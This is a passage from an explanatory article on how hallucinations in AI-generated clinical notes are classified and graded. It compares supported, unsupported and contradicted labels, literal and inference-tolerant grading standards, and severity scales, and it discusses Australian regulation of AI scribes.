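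Of the 127 errors, 20 were statements that the conversation did not support, either additions or wrong outputs. One addition was that a patient was using a medication for flare-ups, when the patient had not mentioned any flare-ups in a while. One wrong output linked the contrast (a dye used in scans) to the wrong test. The 19 pieces of misplaced text were true to the conversation, so they would pass a faithfulness check. The two products had similar totals, 66 errors and 61, but misplaced text accounted for 4 of the first product's errors and 15 of the second's.

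The definitions in this scheme don't refer to a source record. An addition counts as an error only if it is inappropriate or irrelevant, so a relevant detail that nobody mentioned, such as the age of 54, might not count. A related scheme, *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, also separates errors in the system's input from errors in its output. This can help find the cause of a mistake, such as a misheard word, but it doesn't change whether the resulting statement is supported.

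*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical rule for telling contradicted statements from unsupported ones. GPT-4 and an older model summarised clinicians' notes from 100 emergency department visits at a San Francisco hospital, and emergency medicine residents checked the summaries for omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. An inaccuracy is information that is not factual or that the original note contradicts, while a hallucination is fabricated information that the note does not contain. The reviewers labelled an error an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct value and a hallucination if it didn't.

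One evaluation of GPT-4 summaries separates inaccuracies, which correspond roughly to contradicted statements, from hallucinations, which correspond roughly to unsupported ones. For example, one summary gave the result of an eye-movement examination as positive when the note recorded it as negative, which is an inaccuracy. Another included follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the note never mentioned, which is a hallucination. The CREOLA scheme and the rehabilitation audit define hallucination more broadly, to include contradictions. GPT-4's summaries had hallucinations in 42% of cases and inaccuracies in 10%, and under either of the broader definitions both would be counted together as hallucinations.

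### Four statements under every scheme

The table applies each scheme to four invented statements about the man with stomach pain. He said he took 400 mg of ibuprofen and had some nausea. Nobody mentioned fever, and the doctor never named a diagnosis. The entries follow from the published definitions, but human graders might sometimes choose differently.

| Scheme | Wrong dose: "His ibuprofen dose is 800 mg." | Invented symptom: "He has had a fever." | Inferred diagnosis: "He has peptic ulcer disease." | Half right: "He has had nausea and a fever." |
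|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used here | Contradicted | Unsupported | Depends on the standard | Partial support |
| Two labels, literal standard | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Five tiers | Hallucinated (Tier 5) | Hallucinated (Tier 4) | Supported (Tier 3) | Hallucinated (no tier of its own) |
| VeriFact | Not Supported | Not Addressed | Supported if the grader accepts the inference, otherwise probably Not Supported | Not Supported |
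| Verifiable by Construction | Contradicted | Not supported | Not settled by the definitions | Partially supported |
| Rehabilitation audit | Hallucination | Hallucination | Deduction | Probably hallucination |
| CREOLA | Probably fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication or causality | Fabrication |
| Patient-safety classes | Wrong output | Addition | Addition, or no error | Addition |
| Emergency-department study | Inaccuracy | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, for the fever only |

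VeriFact labels the invented fever Not Addressed when it stands alone, but Not Supported when the sentence also contains the true detail about nausea. That is the same label it gives the wrong dose. A clinician who took Not Supported to mean that the record conflicts with the statement would search for evidence against the fever and find none.

The last three schemes in the table count errors, so the true half of a mixed sentence doesn't affect the count. An evaluator using one of them records only the fever. This makes the error easier to correct, but evaluators can't calculate the percentage of supported statements unless they also count the correct statements.

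Labels vary most for the inferred diagnosis, from Supported to Hallucinated. The emergency-department entry closely resembles an earlier case in which the original note gave no final diagnosis, but the summary attributed the patient's problem to a likely cyst or surgery. Reviewers recorded this as a hallucination.

### Severity

Since none of these labels measures harm, several groups grade severity separately, after they have decided whether a statement has support.

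Asgari and colleagues first called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. By this definition, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. They then gave the major errors a risk score that combines how often such an error occurs with how bad the consequences could be, a method borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices. The five levels of consequence are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic.

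In the first step, "major" means a possible change to diagnosis or treatment, but on the second scale it includes the death of one patient. The top level, catastrophic, applies only when several patients die or suffer permanent, life-changing harm, so an error in one person's note would rarely reach it, although a fault repeated across thousands of notes could.

In the Japanese study, which used the first step of this method, 10 of the 19 hallucinations were major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with 5 of the 12 contextual errors. This suggests that an error's type may be somewhat related to its severity, but six fabrications are too few to rely on.

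Williams and colleagues used a finer scale, adapted from a US government health agency's scale for patient harm. It runs from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). A score of 1 means possible distress or inconvenience, 2 a possible need for extra treatment, 3 possible temporary harm and 4 possible permanent harm. One senior emergency physician scored every error in GPT-4's summaries, and the mean score was 0.57.

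The low mean of 0.57 can't be compared directly with the 42% of summaries that had hallucinations, because it is an average over individual errors, including omissions. For hallucinations alone the mean was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Contradicted statements (inaccuracies) may therefore be somewhat more dangerous than unsupported ones (hallucinations), although there were only ten inaccuracies and their scores varied widely.

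The low mean also reflects what the hallucinations were about. In 15 of the 48 that the researchers listed, GPT-4 had filled a blank left when personal details were removed from the note, for instance by supplying "headache" where a word was missing. Notes in daily use don't have those blanks, so part of the 42% comes from the research data. Another 11 were outpatient appointments that nobody had arranged, and 7 were general warnings about when to return to hospital. Many of these additions would do little harm, though a patient could waste time waiting for a nonexistent appointment.

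An average can also hide a rare serious error. The highest score in the study, a 6, went to a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4, and every other error scored 3 or less. A hospital deciding whether to use such a tool would need to know the highest score as well as the average of 0.57.

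Some definitions consider potential harm as well as whether the source supports a statement. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails, "especially when such additions could affect patient care". A grader using this definition might pass a harmless invention and fail a risky one, even though the reference text supports neither.

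A generated document may even need to add harmless information that its source lacks. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* evaluates plain-language documents for cancer patients, based on the conclusions of specialists who review the genetics of their tumours. These documents have to explain terms that the specialists' report uses without explanation, so a scheme that counts every addition as an error would penalise the explanations patients need. The researchers instead recorded the type of each error separately from its severity, which they graded minor, major or critical.

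## Why is an unsupported statement hard to tell from a contradicted one?

Suppose the generated text says the man with stomach pain is allergic to sulfonamides, when he had named only penicillin. The statement is contradicted if he was giving a complete list of his allergies, but only unsupported if sulfonamides didn't come up.

Even when something in the record seems to conflict with the note, the two may not be about the same thing, because charts contain many repeated tests, changed doses and symptoms that come and go.

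### When silence counts as denial

Database researchers distinguish two ways of reading a gap in a record. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, while under the closed-world assumption the record is complete, so a missing statement is false. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes the paper that named these assumptions, which describes closed-world answers as the result of "failure to find a proof". The closed-world reading suits a railway timetable, where an unlisted 3 a.m. train doesn't run, but not a diary, whose owner may have eaten breakfast without mentioning it.

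Many records are complete only in parts. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, test whether language models can handle such records. One of their examples is a software service that has passed its tests but has no recorded approval for release. If the record lists every approval, the service doesn't have one. Otherwise nobody can tell. They settle each question in a fixed order:

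1. If the recorded facts and rules establish the statement, it is true.
2. If they don't, but the record explicitly denies the statement, it is false.
3. If the record does neither, the answer depends on the reading. The statement is unknown on the open-world reading and false on the closed-world reading. On a mixed reading, called the local closed-world assumption, it is false if the record is complete for that kind of fact and unknown if not.

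A statement is supported if it is true according to the record, contradicted if it is false, and unsupported if the record leaves its truth unknown. A statement that is explicitly denied in the record is contradicted however evaluators interpret the record, and their interpretation matters only when the record doesn't address the statement.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, describes a shortcut for deciding which parts of a record are complete, which is to assume that a record giving at least one value of some kind gives them all. By that rule, the man who named penicillin as an allergy has no other drug allergies, while the allergies of a patient who said nothing about them remain unknown. The shortcut works less well elsewhere, since the man also mentioned a bad knee, but that doesn't mean his other joints are fine.

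### Medical records invite both readings

Allergy lists show the problem most clearly, because an empty list could mean that the patient has no known allergies or that nobody asked. In FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, an empty list can carry a code for why it is empty, as SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* explains. An official example from HL7, which publishes the standard, goes further and stores "No Known Allergy" as its own entry, with a date and the status "confirmed".

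A transcript or typed note has no such codes. Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, argue that language models have no built-in way to tell "an absence of evidence from evidence of absence". Their paper is a conceptual argument from a company that builds patient-record software, and it reports no experiments, but the allergy example supports the point. A judge that reads "allergies: latex, cefazolin" cannot tell whether anyone asked about penicillin.

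Notes also contain explicit denials, often introduced by "denies". The doctor asked the man whether he had seen blood in his stool or vomit, or had black stools, and he said no. A note that he had vomited blood would be contradicted whether or not the grader takes his list of symptoms to be complete. Nobody asked about fever, so an invented fever is contradicted only if the grader takes the list to be complete, and is otherwise unsupported. A denial covers only what was asked. If a doctor asks about bowel cancer in the family and the patient answers "no family history", that answer doesn't rule out a family history of diabetes.

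Examination findings are harder to judge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* points out that doctors record normal findings in standard phrases even if nobody has said them aloud. The note about the man describes him as "alert, in no acute distress", which neither speaker said. When an earlier note like this is the source record, its standard phrases count as evidence, so "lungs clear" contradicts a later claim that the patient was wheezing that day. If the earlier note describes only the abdomen, the claim is unsupported, unless the grader assumes that a doctor who heard a wheeze would have recorded it.

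Telling a judge which reading to use may not be enough. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six language models short invented cases, each in three versions with the same facts but a different rule for missing information. In 192 of the cases, the correct answer depended on the rule. The share of these cases in which a model answered all three versions correctly ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of all the questions correctly but got all three versions right in only 77% of the 192 cases.

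The usual mistake was to answer "unknown" when the instructions made the answer "false". Mistral Medium 3.5 was right only 57% of the time when the mixed rule treated the relevant facts as complete, so that a missing fact counted as false. A judge that made this mistake would label some contradicted statements unsupported. Maverick's score shows that a model can follow the rules when they are explicit, but in medical grading they often aren't. Neither VeriFact's prompt nor the criteria in *Beyond Literal Summarization* specify which parts of a record to treat as complete.

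### Whether two statements are about the same thing

Under a strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true in any possible world. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, used a looser definition that requires only that the two be extremely unlikely to be true together. They count "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. They also require both sentences to describe the same event. In one of their examples, one sentence gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as 25 miles and the other gives the diameter of Titan, a moon of Saturn, as 5,100 kilometres. These figures would conflict only if they described the same moon.

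An evaluator can find a statement unsupported without knowing whether it and the source describe the same thing. A text that doesn't give Titan's size doesn't support a claim about Titan's size, whichever moon the text describes. Calling the claim contradicted is more demanding, because the evaluator has to know that both figures refer to the same moon. When de Marneffe and colleagues added a filter to their contradiction-detection program to remove pairs of texts about different events, the share of its reported contradictions that were correct rose from 55% to 62%. The program still found only about a third of the contradictions in the development data used for this comparison.

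Whether an event can happen more than once helps evaluators judge whether two statements conflict. If one report places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and another places it in Washington, they conflict, because he was killed only once. Two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys in different places probably describe two attacks. Likewise, a patient's appendix can be removed only once, so two dates for the operation conflict, but two dates for a chest X-ray probably mean two X-rays.

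Whether a statement contradicts the record also depends on how many answers a question can have. A prescription has one dose at a time, so a recorded dose rules out any other. But a patient can have several allergies, so one recorded allergy doesn't by itself contradict a statement that the patient has another.

Datasets for natural language inference, the task that gave medical graders their three labels, differ on whether to assume that the two sentences in a pair describe the same event. Older datasets did not assume it, according to *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018), so a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic would be neutral. The Stanford photo-caption dataset did assume it. Bowman and colleagues, who built that dataset, saw problems with both choices. If the sentences can describe different events, only sweeping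 general statements can contradict each other. If they must describe the same event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since one event can't be both.

They solved this by tying both sentences to one photograph, which also fixes the moment. The instructions explain that dogs can't be running and sitting at once, which is true within a single photo. A later dataset, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), extended the task to other kinds of text. Its creators expected annotators to disagree about whether two sentences described the same event, but after the instructions were piloted and revised, agreement was almost as high as it had been for the captions. A shared convention can therefore work, at least for sentence pairs written for the task.

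Romanov and Shivade brought the three labels into clinical text with MedNLI, their dataset of sentences from patient notes. They replaced the photograph with a single patient's medical history, so both sentences in a pair are about the same patient but not necessarily the same time. In one pair, the first sentence describes a patient who became increasingly breathless in hospital and needed a pressure mask and then a high-oxygen mask. The second is "The patient is on room air", meaning without extra oxygen. The label is contradiction, which is right for that moment. But the same patient may well have been on room air on arrival or at discharge, and a discharge summary could correctly say so. Only one clinician labelled each pair in the final dataset, so there was no check on whether another clinician would have assumed the same moment.

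### Findings that change

Findings can change within a single note. Chung and colleagues reproduce an intensive-care note about a 61-year-old man with a blocked bowel. According to the history of his illness, he had no fever, but further down, the note records a temperature of 103°F at 5:36 that morning. If a summary says "the patient had a fever", one line supports it and the other seems to contradict it, though each is correct for its own time. VeriFact's timestamps wouldn't help, because they give the time of each fact's source note, and both facts came from the same note.

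Pissarra and Souza propose storing four timestamps with each piece of evidence: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it and when the system took it into account. The event time would let a judge tell the two temperatures apart. It would also help with late paperwork, such as a discharge summary that reaches the chart in February but describes an event in January.

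A grader can't resolve every conflict in a chart by following the latest entry. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other sources, and found two main reasons for them. Either information had changed as people learned more, as when a death toll rises, or different people saw the same event differently. Charts contain both kinds of contradiction. If an early note gives a diagnosis of asthma and a later one withdraws it, the grader can follow the later note. But if a doctor attributes a patient's confusion to infection and a nurse later records that he took the wrong pill, the later entry doesn't cancel the earlier one, because he could have been confused for both reasons.

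### Six cases under both readings

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes for errors. Four of the cases below come from their study. The other two are the sulfonamide example and VeriFact's summary of the man with the infected bile duct.

| Statement in the generated text | What the source record contains | Open-world reading | Closed-world reading |
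|---|---|---|---|
| He is allergic to sulfonamides. | Asked about drug allergies, he names penicillin. | Unsupported | Contradicted |
| Paracetamol, 500 mg up to four times daily | The clinician prescribes up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| He was intubated because of worsening septic shock. | Staff intubated him for a procedure. | Partial support: the event has support, the cause does not | Contradicted |
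| The clinic performed an ECG today. | The ECG still has to be arranged with reception. | Unsupported | Contradicted |
| On examination, the patient has a rash. | On the telephone, the clinician says that an examination isn't possible. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Thumb spica applied. | The clinician proposes a thumb spica (a splint), then retracts it and chooses a wrist brace. | Contradicted | Contradicted |

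The halved paracetamol dose is the simplest conflict, since both figures clearly describe the same prescription. The note records what the clinician prescribed, so it conflicts with the source, although someone could defend it on the grounds that a patient who takes one tablet at a time stays within the limit.

The intubation claim is contradicted only if the recorded reason was the only one. The patient was in septic shock from an infected bile duct, and the procedure was to drain that duct, so the shock and the procedure could both have been reasons. A grader who assumes that the nursing notes would have mentioned any other reason will call the claim contradicted. VeriFact's own label, Not Supported, covers both contradiction and partial support, so graders using it don't have to decide between them.

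The statement that an ECG was done is unsupported, rather than contradicted, only if staff could have done the test after the recording stopped. A grader who treats the transcript as a full account of the visit will call the statement contradicted, and most readers would probably agree. Fox and colleagues found related errors in which notes recorded an offer as an action. In one case, the note listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

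In ten consultations, two of the three scribes recorded examination findings although the transcript showed that no examination had taken place. During the telephone call about the rash, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The label depends on how much of the note the grader sees. The claim "the patient has a rash" is supported by the patient's own account. The transcript contradicts the implication that a clinician examined the rash, which only the section heading conveys. A program that splits the note into atomic claims and drops the headings will miss the error.

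In the thumb-spica case, the clinician immediately retracted the proposal by saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any of the published categories they used, and all their examples of it come from one consultation, so it may be rare. Under the three labels used here, it is a clear contradiction if the checker reads both remarks, but a checker whose search returned only the proposal would miss the conflict.

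In a seventh case, also from Fox and colleagues, the recording has a gap that neither reading was designed to handle. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible, and the scribe wrote down an allergy to aspirin. The closed-world reading doesn't apply, because the patient may have listed allergies that the recording didn't capture. The statement is unsupported, and it could be dangerous because doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks.

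The study also suggests which errors are easiest to establish. Its AI reviewers had to reject any proposed error if they could reasonably defend the note. They upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measured values, 8.0% of those about history recorded as examination findings, and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. The reviewers could also reject an error as trivial, so these figures don't measure how hard it is to choose between "unsupported" and "contradicted". But they fit the cases above, since a wrong number is harder to defend than a plan recorded as done.

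### Slips in published examples

VeriFact's score sheet for the man with the infected bile duct lists two claims that the judge could not find in the chart. The judge labeled the first, that he arrived vomiting, as Not Addressed because the retrieved facts don't mention it. It labeled the second, that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, as Not Supported for the same reason. By VeriFact's own definitions, a claim that the record doesn't mention belongs under Not Addressed.

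According to the score sheet, the man also had extensive heart problems, which may explain the difference. If the judge took his recorded heart problems as a complete list, the absence of cardiomyopathy would count against the claim. But in the penicillin example in the judge's prompt, a list of other allergies counts as no evidence. Alternatively, the judge may have seen the heart problems as partial support for cardiomyopathy, which would make Not Supported correct. The score sheet isn't enough to determine how the judge reasoned, because the reasons in it are a model's summary of longer explanations.

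*Beyond Literal Summarization* makes the opposite mistake in its diabetes example, where it counts a family history that the patient had denied as overreach. The definitions allow this because a claim that the patient has denied also has no basis in what he said, so it fits both tiers. A rule to check for a conflict first would remove the overlap.

In the paper's worked example, a man with stomach pain named one drug allergy and one illness in his family, his father's ulcers. The paper labels an invented sulfonamide allergy a contradiction but an invented family history of colorectal cancer overreach, although each claim adds an item to a list of one. One possible reason is that, in the transcript, the doctor asked directly about drug allergies, so the man had a reason to name them all, whereas he mentioned his father's ulcers unprompted while talking about his own health. If this is why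 the labels differ, the grading guide would need to state it, because another grader could easily treat the two lists alike.

### Three labels or two?

Unsupported and contradicted statements need separate labels mainly because they call for different corrections. The transcript gives the correct figure for the halved paracetamol dose, but someone has to ask the patient about the aspirin allergy.

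The labels also rest on different evidence. To show that a statement is contradicted, an evaluator can quote one conflicting passage, which a colleague can check in seconds. "Unsupported" means that the evaluator searched the record and found nothing, and a better search may find support or a conflict. A grading guide could therefore require a quotation for every contradiction. This would expose cases like the cardiomyopathy claim, where the only reason given is that the chart doesn't mention it.

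The argument for merging the unsupported and contradicted labels is that people don't apply the boundary between them consistently. In the VeriFact study, when at least one clinician had given a statement a particular negative label, the clinicians agreed only 31% to 51% of the time. VeriFact tended to label statements Not Supported where the clinicians chose Not Addressed, and its agreement with them improved when the researchers merged the two labels. A count of contradictions isn't much use for comparing two scribes if it depends on who did the grading.

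Bowman and colleagues merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "non-entailment" to test some older programs on their captions. Two labels would also be enough for a hospital that only wants to know how much of a draft lacks full support, and graders would not have to decide what it means when the record doesn't mention something. But an evaluator who records only two labels must go back to the notes to tell unsupported statements, such as an invented allergy, from contradicted ones, such as a halved dose. Recording three labels avoids this, and two of them can still be merged later.

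## When does a clinical inference count as supported?

A doctor examined a man with stomach pain and never named a diagnosis, but the generated note lists peptic ulcer disease. Whether the transcript supports that diagnosis depends on the grading standard. A literal standard accepts only what the source record states explicitly, while an inference-tolerant standard also accepts what a trained clinician would reasonably infer from it.

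Rewording falls between stating and inferring, so graders need a rule for it under either standard. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) offer one for everyday text in *Entailed Between the Lines*. They call a statement explicitly entailed if it follows from the words and grammar of the source, including through synonyms and paraphrase. An implied statement needs a further step, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the world. In one of their examples, a shopper who has forgotten his bag tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. The statement that he needs to buy a bag is explicitly entailed, and the statement that the shop doesn't give bags away is implied.

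By this rule, "postprandial pain" is an explicit match for "pain after I eat" because they mean the same thing, while "peptic ulcer disease" is an inference. A literal grader can therefore accept the medical term and still reject the diagnosis, though in practice some reject both.

### The case for the literal standard

The main attraction of requiring the record to state a claim explicitly is that people can trace every label. For each supported statement, the grader can point to a line in the source, and a colleague who has never met the patient can read that line and agree or object. An inference is harder to check because two competent doctors can draw different conclusions from the same symptoms.

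*AgenticSum* (2026) still uses this standard in a system that drafts a clinical summary, looks for hallucinated sentences and rewrites them. The system's checking instructions require the source to support each statement explicitly and unambiguously, and they forbid the use of clinical knowledge or plausible inference. The aim of these rules is to reduce confirmation bias. For example, a model trained on many accounts of burning stomach pain and daily ibuprofen may add an ulcer to the note because ulcers are common in such patients. A similar model grading the note may accept the ulcer for the same reason.

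A literal standard also protects the record of what the doctor thought. The next doctor will read a diagnosis in a signed note as the signing doctor's own conclusion. If the software inferred it, the signing doctor may never have reached that conclusion. The doctor can delete the diagnosis before signing, but a plausible one is probably easier to overlook than an absurd one, and it may be copied into later notes.

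Language models often make such inferences. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examined summaries of everyday conversations. In one, a couple argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son", which neither of them had said. Ferracane and colleagues called this kind of error a circumstantial inference. It accounted for about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller language model, but only 1% of the errors in summaries by an older type of summarisation program. They thought such inferences could be reasonable in casual conversation, but warned that inferring diabetes from a medical conversation about blood sugar matters more than inferring a family tie.

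### The case for tolerating inference

A medical note is supposed to translate what the patient said into clinical terms. For example, when a patient with stomach pain says the burning "goes up into my chest", the note may say that the pain radiates retrosternally (behind the breastbone). If a grader marks that as a hallucination, the note's error rate will include the grader's mistake.

People also leave out what they both know. Ferracane and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. A patient who has taken metformin for years may discuss the dose and the next HbA1c test (a measure of average blood sugar) without either person saying "diabetes". Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a 2025 paper from a company that makes an AI scribe, gives diabetes here as an example of a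 reasonable inference. Doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, so the inference isn't certain, but a note that left out the diabetes would puzzle the next reader.

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from Augnito, argues that if graders penalise every inference, developers trying to improve their scores may train their models to stop making inferences. The Assessment section would then lack the reasoning it exists to record.

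*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination literally, as information "not verifiable in the call audio". The study used 31 recorded calls in which doctors arranged to send patients with suspected heart attacks to a hospital in Tennessee. Software transcribed the calls and GPT-4o summarised them. Two resident physicians then listened to each recording and rated its summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucination.

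In one call, the referring doctor said the patient had cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and an altered mental state. The summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Other summaries described a patient's circulation as stable or unstable, based on vital signs or on a description of the patient as pale or sweating. The residents labelled these inferences hallucinations because nobody on the call had stated them, though they didn't say the inferences were wrong. Freedom from hallucination averaged 4.4, tied with thoroughness for the lowest of the eight scores. Wrenn and colleagues suggest treating that score as a worst case.

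The model's instructions partly explain the result. They required the number of minutes since the chest pain started and any information about "hemodynamic stability", meaning whether circulation is adequate. In seven of the 31 summaries, the model inferred a time that nobody had stated. The instructions therefore called for conclusions that the callers might not have stated, and under the study's definition of hallucination those conclusions were errors.

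However, the lack of objections doesn't show that the inferences were right. Confusion in a patient with cirrhosis can also come from an infection or low blood sugar, and the residents had no information beyond the call.

### The same notes under two judges

*Beyond Literal Summarization* tested both standards on the same notes. A language model wrote a SOAP note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts from specialties such as cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. An automated judge then graded the notes under two sets of instructions.

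The literal instructions told the judge to act as a medical fact checker. It had to extract every factual claim from the note and mark as hallucinated anything that the speakers had not directly stated. The inference-tolerant instructions told it to act as an expert in clinical documentation and take each claim through five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from all four SOAP sections for a direct mention, synonym or paraphrase.
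3. If there is one, label the claim Supported and stop.
4. If there isn't, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a change into medical terminology. If so, label it Supported and stop.
5. Otherwise, label it Hallucinated and give the reason.

Under its safety rules, the tolerant judge still always fails drugs, doses and tests that the source doesn't mention, diagnoses that don't fit the symptoms, and contradictions.

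The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge, 9.1% with the tolerant judge and 10.4% with human annotators. The researchers concluded that most of what the literal judge flagged was valid clinical writing, and that the tolerant judge came close to human judgement.

The first part of that conclusion is convincing for many of the claims the paper prints. It shows ten on which the two judges disagreed. Five are rewordings, such as "emesis" for vomiting and lisinopril for the brand name Zestril. A literal standard can accept these, and the definition used by Havaldar and colleagues counts synonyms as explicit. The other five are inferences, including the two diagnoses, peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore reflects accepting both synonyms and inferences. A literal judge that accepted synonyms would probably have scored between the two, but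 the paper doesn't test one.

The two judges differed in more than their instructions. For each claim, the tolerant judge received entries from a medical knowledge base built from SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms), ICD-10 (a classification of diagnoses) and lists of drug names. It also checked each claim against facts from the whole consultation. The literal judge lacked that step, so it could fail a line in the Plan about avoiding penicillin even though the allergy appeared under Subjective. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the fall came from the wording of the instructions. Wording alone can have a large effect. When Fox and colleagues changed only the review instruction, the share of proposed errors that were upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

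The match with the human annotators is weaker evidence than it looks, because two graders can reject claims at similar rates and still disagree about individual claims. Suppose the annotators reject ten of a note's 100 claims and the judge rejects nine. If all nine are among the annotators' ten, the judge and the annotators agree on 99 claims. If none are, they agree on only 81, and the judge has missed every error the annotators found. The paper compares only the rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

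The paper also doesn't report how many annotators checked the notes, what instructions they had or how often they agreed, though it thanks one named doctor for verifying the notes manually. The instructions matter most. If the annotators were told to accept reasonable inferences, they and the tolerant judge applied the same rule, so their agreement doesn't show that the rule is right. Augnito also has a commercial interest in a standard that gives generated notes a lower error rate.

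According to the paper, tolerance did not make the judge more lenient towards real fabrications. As evidence, it reports that both judges rejected the claims that the man with stomach pain had a family history of colorectal cancer and that he was allergic to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the published sample note, and both are easy to reject. A fabricated detail that looks like ordinary medical writing would be a harder test.

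### Inferences that go too far

The sample note contains several such details. The man said he had smoked for about fifteen years before he quit, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for one year, so the figure implies that he smoked a pack a day, which nobody mentioned. At half a pack a day it would be 7.5, and at two packs it would be 30. The difference matters because doctors use pack-years to estimate the risk of lung disease. The phrase adds a quantity, even though it looks like a translation into medical terms, which the tolerant judge is supposed to accept. The paper doesn't report how either judge graded it.

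The line "alert, in no acute distress" has a similar gap. The tolerant instructions count a standard phrase like this as supported if the patient's vital signs are normal. The paper accepts the line on the grounds that this patient's were normal, but the transcript doesn't contain any vital signs, so that evidence is itself an assumption.

A note can also overstate how certain a diagnosis is. The paper gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an inference it allows, but the sample note drops "likely" and lists the disease outright. Burning pain, daily ibuprofen and a father with ulcers make an ulcer plausible, but the doctor was still ordering tests. Even under a tolerant standard, a grader could reasonably accept "possible peptic ulcer" and reject "peptic ulcer disease".

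The most doubtful inferences are about what the doctor did or decided. The paper says the literal judge was wrong to flag, among other entries, an order for an HbA1c test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes. But the Plan records what this doctor decided, and the fact that ordering the test would be good practice doesn't show that this doctor ordered it. If the note lists an order that nobody placed, staff may wait for a result that will never arrive. Accepting the entry also violates the judge's own minimum standard, under which any test that nobody mentioned fails.

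The sample note's suggestion to consider referring the man to a stomach specialist has the same problem. The tolerant judge accepted it because guidelines recommend referral if treatment fails, although the doctor had only asked to see him again in four weeks. A grading guide could avoid these cases by allowing inferences about the patient's condition but requiring direct evidence for any claim that someone said, did or ordered something. The residents in the heart-attack study made a similar distinction. When a summary reported a drug as given but the caller had only considered it or had it ready, Wrenn and colleagues counted that as an inaccuracy, not an inference.

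The tolerant procedure can also miss a contradiction, because it stops at the first mention of the claim and none of its five steps searches for conflicting evidence. In the thumb-spica case, a judge could find the clinician's proposal and label the claim Supported before reaching the retraction. The safety floor forbids that result, but a judge that stops early won't see the conflict.

### Where Australian regulators draw the line

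In Australia, inference also has legal consequences for the companies that make scribes. Under guidance from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, a scribe is not a medical device if it only turns conversations into written records, without adding clinical content or suggestions "not explicitly stated by the health professional". A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, or generates clinical conclusions, is likely to be a medical device. The supplier must then enter it in a national register before selling it, unless an exemption applies.

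The rule allows rewording. Harradine (2026), in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation for the regulator, lists basic edits that improve grammar or standardise language among the functions of an ordinary scribe. Such a scribe could write "postprandial" for "after a meal", but it couldn't add a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment recommendation or a prognosis that the clinician never stated. The guidance applies the same principle to billing and diagnosis codes. An ordinary scribe can suggest a code for a condition named in the conversation, but it can't deduce one from implicit information.

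The regulator, the TGA, judges what a product is for by its design and marketing as well as the maker's description. Neither a stray diagnosis in one note nor a disclaimer is therefore enough to determine the product's purpose. In one of the TGA's examples, a company describes its scribe as purely administrative and says it gives no clinical suggestions, but its "insights" feature proposes diagnoses and follow-up. The TGA treats that scribe as a medical device.

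Scribe features that suggest diagnoses or treatments seem to be common. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, a news item from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), quotes an earlier report by the TGA, the Australian regulator, in which users said that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not identified. The TGA has since asked developers for information about their products, and in July 2026 it was still reviewing the replies, according to Harradine.

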